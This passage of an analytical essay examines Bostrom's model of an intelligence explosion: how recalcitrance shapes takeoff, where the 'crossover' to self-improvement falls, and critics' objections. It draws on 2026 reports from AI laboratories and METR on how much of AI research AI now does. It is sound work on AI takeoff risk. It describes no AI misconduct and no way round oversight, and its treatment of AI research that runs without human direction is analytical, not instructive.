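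Bostrom's version of this case has an 18-month doubling, which he called roughly in line with Moore's law (the long-run growth in computing power per dollar) combined with advances in software, so the divergence comes 18 months after the crossover. He inferred the falling recalcitrance from the historical trend. If constant effort produces steady doublings, each doubling takes the same effort as the last but adds twice as much. He acknowledged in a note that effort had not been constant, since the chip industry's investment and workforce had grown, and he relied on software gains to make up the difference. If effort had doubled every time performance did, the same trend would imply constant recalcitrance, and exponential growth instead of a divergence.

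Benthall, unlike Bostrom, worked through the opposite case, in which recalcitrance rises with intelligence. With *R* = *kI*, the growth rate is (*c* + *I*)/(*kI*). If the system starts at a tenth of *c*, its growth rate falls from 11/*k* to 2/*k* at the crossover, then continues to fall toward 1/*k*. Benthall concluded that there would be no intelligence explosion. He was wrong, though, to write that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. Bostrom says in the book that people often make the easiest improvements first and that the rest are harder.

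The table gives all three systems the same recalcitrance at the start, so that they set off from *c*/10 at the same speed.

| Recalcitrance | Start to crossover | Crossover to 10*c* | Crossover to 100*c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 8.6 years | 25 years | 57 years |
| Falls as 1/*I* | 29.5 months | 10.4 months | 11.8 months |
| Rises as *I* | 44 years | about 1,050 years | about 13,700 years |

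All three systems reach the crossover, but only one explodes within a few years. Growth in the constant case is exponential but settles at one doubling every ten years.

More generally, if recalcitrance is proportional to *I*ᵃ, the rate of growth long after the crossover is proportional to *I*¹⁻ᵃ. If *a* is negative, intelligence diverges in finite time. Growth is exponential only if *a* is exactly 0. When *a* is ½, intelligence grows as the square of time, and when *a* is 1, it grows at a constant rate. Above 1, growth keeps slowing but never stops. Ord uses the same family of curves and notes that economists call the exponential case a "knife-edge", because a slight change in the exponent makes growth faster or slower than exponential.

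Ord showed that the divergence disappears if each round of improvement takes some minimum time. Suppose the project with falling recalcitrance can upgrade its system only every six months, and each upgrade delivers six months of growth at the rate the previous version had reached. Twelve months after the crossover, when the smooth curve has gone to infinity, the system is at 3.3*c*. It reaches 34*c* after 24 months and about 440*c* after 30. This growth is still extremely fast, but it gives people time to respond that they would not have under the smooth curve.

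The crossover is defined by the system's share of the total effort, so a project can reach it by losing its staff. If the system at *c*/10 lost all outside help, it would cross over because only its own effort would remain. Total effort would fall from 1.1*c* to 0.1*c*, so the system would improve at one eleventh of its former speed. Crossing over is therefore not enough to set off an explosion, and what happens afterwards depends on recalcitrance.

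### Grace's Google example

To illustrate the crossover, Grace imagined that Google makes it 10 percent faster to find things with its search engine. Google's staff also use search, so the improvement helps them make the next one. But if they spend only a couple of minutes a day searching, about 0.5 percent of their working hours, the improvement saves them about 0.05 percent of their time, so work on the next one goes 1.0005 times as fast.

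In Bostrom's model, a 10 percent rise in *I* increases total effort by 10 percent times the system's share of that effort. At the crossover the increase is 5 percent. For Google's search engine it is 0.05 percent. This suggests a practical test, at least for products whose quality we can measure, of whether making the product 10 percent better speeds up work on the next version by 5 percent. Grace then imagined a Google that also drove its employees' cars, coordinated their meals and organized their thoughts, so that improving everything by 10 percent made them close to 10 percent more productive. She counted that as the crossover, although about half as much feedback would have been enough.

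The example also shows a problem with Bostrom's wording. If "the system" is Google the company, then its own engineers do most of the work of improving it, and it crossed over long ago. Grace avoids this by defining the crossover as the point at which a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs. By her definition, Google hasn't crossed over, because it doesn't produce its most important input, its engineers.

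She also compared two projects that start at a tenth of the world's size and grow equally fast at first. One supplies all its own inputs, while the other gets most of them from the world. The self-sufficient project takes off much sooner because all its inputs grow with it. If we apply the falling-recalcitrance case to her comparison, the self-sufficient project diverges after about 16 months and the other after about 41.5. So an observer can't tell how close a project is to an explosion from its size and growth rate alone.

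### Where the system ends

Bostrom recognized that two AIs might each be good at improving the other but poor at improving themselves. He proposed treating them as parts of one larger system. But the same reasoning applies to an AI and the company that trains it, or to the company and its chip suppliers, and the crossover point changes each time the system is defined to include more.

Suppose first that the system is one model and the software that runs it, and take the chips, data and research plan as given. Most of the remaining work is programming, so the crossover comes roughly when the AI outdoes the human coders. This may already have happened in places. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. In a test of speeding up a small model's training code, Claude Mythos Preview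 averaged a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold one.

If the system is instead a company's AIs together with the successors they help to build, the company's human researchers count as outside effort. Improving this system includes deciding which experiments to run and which results to trust, and Anthropic reports that Claude still has large gaps there. In one project, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of a performance gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97 percent, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Since Bostrom required the system to lead in every significant dimension, this crossover cannot happen until AI can do all of AI research.

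The widest choice of system is all AI and the industry that supplies it. Then everyone who designs chips, builds factories or runs power stations contributes outside effort. A chip factory also needs chemicals, optics and machine tools, whose makers have suppliers of their own. The system would have to automate most of the economy to produce most of these inputs itself.

Wider systems have slower feedback. Ord estimates that an AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, while better methods for the main phase of training take months and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same, so in Bostrom's terms their recalcitrance soon rises. The coding crossover is therefore likely to come first but is the least likely to set off an explosion by itself. Automating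 the economy would remove far more of the bottlenecks, but a warning issued only at that point would probably come much too late.

### Measuring "mainly"

Even after settling what the system is, we would need to measure its share of the effort, and intelligence has no agreed unit. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, but Ord points out that an Elo rating is a logarithm, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Similarly, a logarithmic scale turns the exponential growth in Bostrom's case of constant recalcitrance into the steady growth that Benthall found when recalcitrance rises. Growth that diverges in finite time still diverges on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. The crossover also requires a common unit for human and machine effort, since the model adds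 them together.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking how well AI does software engineering, runs experiments, replicates research, and generates and selects ideas. It says current evaluations mostly cover tasks related to software engineering. There is therefore the least evidence about selecting ideas, where people still contribute most.

AI's share of the work at a single laboratory also depends on how it is measured. By lines of code, Claude does more than four fifths of the work at Anthropic. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff there, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, which would make AI responsible for three quarters of their output. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. People still make most of the decisions about what to work on. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google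 DeepMind, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in his laboratory's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), but that could mean well under half or well over it.

Anthropic's researchers might lose three quarters of their output without the AI, and the AI might lose nearly all of its own without the researchers, because nobody would set its goals. Those shares add up to more than 100 percent, which is impossible if total effort is *c* + *I*. Where people and machines multiply each other's work, there may be no fact about which mainly drives the improvement until the laboratory can do without one of them.

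## Does crossover lead to a rapid takeoff? Bostrom's argument and its critics

Bostrom's equation does not say how fast a takeoff would be, because that depends on how effort and recalcitrance change along the way. He argued that effort would probably rise and recalcitrance would probably fall, and he concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he could not exclude a slow one. In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace set the argument out in ten steps, some of them assumptions that it seems to need but that the book leaves unstated. They come down to four premises:

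1. When AI reaches roughly human level, its recalcitrance will fall or hold steady.
2. People will then put more effort into improving it.
3. The resulting growth will soon bring it to the crossover.
4. Recalcitrance will not rise much between the crossover and superintelligence.

If all four premises hold, AI goes from human level to superintelligence in between minutes and years. Grace cited pages of the book for only the first two premises. She did not think the argument held and considered the third premise the most controversial.

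### Unread books and spare hardware

Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance around human level. A project might have everything but one last insight, and leap ahead once someone finds it. A machine that had just learned to read well could take in the whole internet. Its owners could buy far more hardware. He added that people might underestimate progress below human level because all machines below that level look equally stupid to them.

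Comments in the online discussion of Grace's notes challenged each of these arguments. A machine that reads very fast would probably have read most of the internet on its way to human level, and a project that could gain from cheap hardware would already have bought it. Both gains also happen only once. A single missing insight rarely holds up a large project, and one could make the same argument about any technology. The point about machines that look stupid explains how people might overlook fast progress, but it gives no reason to expect fast progress.

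Language models have borne out the objection about reading, since they took in much of the internet well before they could match people at thinking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, describes the best models of early 2023 as having more general knowledge than any living person, although they did little better than guessing on science questions that required reasoning. Developers had not left hardware idle either. The computing power used in notable training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. In March 2025, power supply and other limits left room for roughly another 10,000-fold increase, but that would take about six years at the same rate.

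One participant in the reading group replied that using up the easy gains early would shorten the takeoff, because part of the work would be finished before it began. If a machine already has superhuman speed and knowledge and lacks only quality of thought, it will be superintelligent as soon as its quality of thought matches a person's. This is a fair point about when to start measuring the takeoff, but it doesn't show that the remaining improvements in reasoning will come easily, which the first premise requires.

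### More money, and what it buys

The second premise has held up best. Bostrom expected interest and investment to grow once machines reached human level, but they grew sooner. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. Revenue pays for computing power, though it is not the same as research spending.

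More funding does not always speed up progress. Grace wanted a case in which funding had changed sharply, and chose renewable energy before she knew what the data would show. Government funding in rich countries rose steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis, but the measures of technical progress she found bore surprisingly little relation to it, and some plotted as almost straight lines. This is one example from a different field, and money may matter more in AI because developers can spend it on computing power, which improves models fairly directly.

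The second premise also works against the third, because the more effort outsiders put in, the more the system must contribute to reach the crossover. Investment brings the crossover closer only if it raises the system's contribution faster than that of the people and companies around it.

### One project against the world

Hanson, in his review of Bostrom's book, doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. A commenter on Grace's notes raised a similar doubt, arguing that effort on many technologies rises all the time without any one project coming to rival the world in producing what that project needs. To expect that of AI, we would need estimates of how much the effort will grow and how far away the crossover is, and Bostrom gave neither.

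The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, quotes an example that Naam used in 2010. Intel designs its chips on computers, and faster chips make those computers better at designing the next ones. This loop had been running for decades, but Intel's growth had slowed. Vinding adds that even a company of Intel's size is a small part of the world economy and depends on the rest of it. The usual reply, which Yudkowsky made about Engelbart's tools, is that the loop did not improve the most important part, the human designers.

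The growth rates in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offer a more direct reply to Hanson. In early 2025, the computing power available for running AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together these trends allowed the number of AI "researchers" to grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grew by about 4 percent. At those rates, AI would go from a tenth of the human research effort to matching it in less than nine months. A project could therefore be small relative to the rest of the world and still overtake it within a year.

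That calculation counts AI workers of a fixed ability and converts the count into an equivalent number of human researchers. If the AI can't do some essential part of the research, more copies of it can't do it either. The 25-fold growth also depends on chips and methods that people still provide, so we can use it to estimate how quickly AI could take over the work once it is good enough, but not when that will be.

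### What the laboratories found in 2026

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is the best evidence that the crossover was still some way off at one leading laboratory. Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. Some components were becoming automated, but people remained involved. According to the news site Decrypt, AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. An internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

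Kavukcuoglu seemed to contradict this in November when he told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in the laboratory's progress, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). However, he did not claim that the loop runs on its own, and he was explaining why Google was releasing models faster. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks from October 13 to November 18, but a company can release more variants of one generation without its best model improving any faster.

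Both statements could also be true of capability itself. If each year's improvements are harder to find than the last, a laboratory whose AI contributes more every year might only maintain its pace. AI would be a major factor in its progress, but the index would still rise in a straight line. In Bostrom's terms, optimization power and recalcitrance would be rising together, which can continue even after the crossover.

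Anthropic's figures suggest faster change. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the figures behind METR's assessment at Anthropic between August and October. On Anthropic's version of a capability index, scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic had understated its earlier scores, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models were less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' were.

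METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's progress was twice as fast as before, AI was responsible for about 40 percent of the total pace. This keeps the earlier assumptions that AI had contributed nothing before the acceleration and that human and machine contributions can be added together. At 1.4 times the earlier pace, AI's share is 23 percent, and at 3 times, the top of METR's range, it is 53 percent. Most of that range is below the crossover, though not far below.

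The contribution is likely to grow. Kinniment and colleagues measured the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need, and found that it is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automation and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. A date that close would support the third premise, but Todd's extrapolation assumes that the last parts of research will be as easy to automate as the first.

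One test of those last parts gave a much less impressive result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts achieved at most 15 percent of its gains, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test used only one technique, so it is weak evidence of how often AI might succeed elsewhere. But it measured the ability to find an idea worth coding, which long coding tasks leave out.

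### Why a share of code is not a share of progress

Suppose that researchers spend a quarter of their time writing code and that AI takes over all of it, working instantly and without errors. A project that took 100 hours now takes 75, so research goes 1.33 times as fast. Although AI writes all the code, it is responsible for a quarter of the new pace. To double the original pace, it would have to take over work that fills half of the researchers' time.

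Measures from Anthropic show the same gap. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Its research staff estimate that their own output has risen about fourfold, and METR later estimated that the pace of progress had about doubled. The three figures have different starting points and dates, but the gains are smaller for measures closer to progress itself.

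The METR researcher Thomas Kwa, speaking for himself and noting that some colleagues disagreed, tried to infer the effect on research from the eightfold increase in code. He pointed out that if work other than coding were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could raise code output only so far. A reader gave the example that if half of the time originally went to other work, even infinitely fast coding could at most double the output. An eightfold increase therefore means that the bottleneck is not strict and that people have started to use code differently, perhaps by testing ideas they would once have dropped. How much this helps depends on how many of the extra ideas are good. In another comment on the post, a reader suggested that a team might test many more product ideas and still find good ones about as often as before.

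The 88 percent figure at Google DeepMind also calls for caution, because it may understate AI's contribution. A person who corrects one line and a person who designs the whole change both count as contributing, so we can't conclude that AI supplied only 12 percent of the progress. *Technical primer*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that humans contribute by setting priorities and judging ideas and results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) treats lines of code, experiments and a capability index as separate outputs, so we can see whether the first two are rising while the index is not.

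### Slow experiments and the returns to research

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, objected that faster thinking can't speed up progress much, because slower processes soon hold it back. Grace listed this among the objections to the third premise, but it applies equally to the fourth. If half of a project's time goes to thinking and half to waiting for experiments, thinking ten times as fast makes the project 1.8 times as fast, and no increase in thinking speed can make it more than twice as fast. Vinding extends the point to the whole economy, arguing that if there were a million times as many agents writing software, the production of hardware and energy would become the bottleneck.

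*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts part of this. It predicts a century of technological progress in less than a decade, with the largest gains in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. AI research falls somewhere between the two. Its experiments run on computers, which avoids the delays of clinical trials, but the largest take months and use many chips.

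In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating if the supply of chips stopped growing. Suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who then look for the next improvement. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1. An *r* of 1 corresponds to constant recalcitrance in Bostrom's model. Eth and Davidson argued that *r* could be above 1.

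Past trends give only a rough idea of *r*. The computing power needed to train a model of given performance has fallen about threefold a year, which is 1.58 doublings of efficiency a year. This implies an *r* of about 1.6 if the total research done doubled every year, or about 0.8 if it quadrupled. The estimate therefore depends on how fast research effort has grown, which is hard to measure when the quality of the researchers matters as much as their number. Both figures are also probably too high, because computing power grew over the same period and some of the improvement came from the additional and larger experiments this allowed.

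The strongest reply to Eth and Davidson is that computing power is scarce. If the supply of chips is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers won't double the pace of research, because they have to share the same capacity for experiments. The table shows what happens if doubling their number makes research only 1.41 times as fast (the square root of 2). In every row the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

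| Returns (*r*) | Gain in research speed from twice as many AI researchers | Time for the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 times | 4 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 6 months |
| 1.5 | 2 times | About 3 weeks |
| 1.5 | 1.41 times | 17 months |

The last two rows have the same returns to research, but progress speeds up in one and slows down in the other. With this shortage of computing power, *r* would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. Even the third row is a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's sense, not a fast one, because unlimited doublings would take about 29 months in total. For all the doublings to fit within a week, the first would have to take about a day and a half, far less than developers now need to train a leading model.

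Better software can partly relieve the shortage of computing power. If a training run needs a third as much as it did a year ago, the same chips can run three times as many such experiments, and more capable researchers might choose more informative ones. The relief is smaller if methods that work in small models fail in large ones, because researchers then have to test them at full scale. METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.
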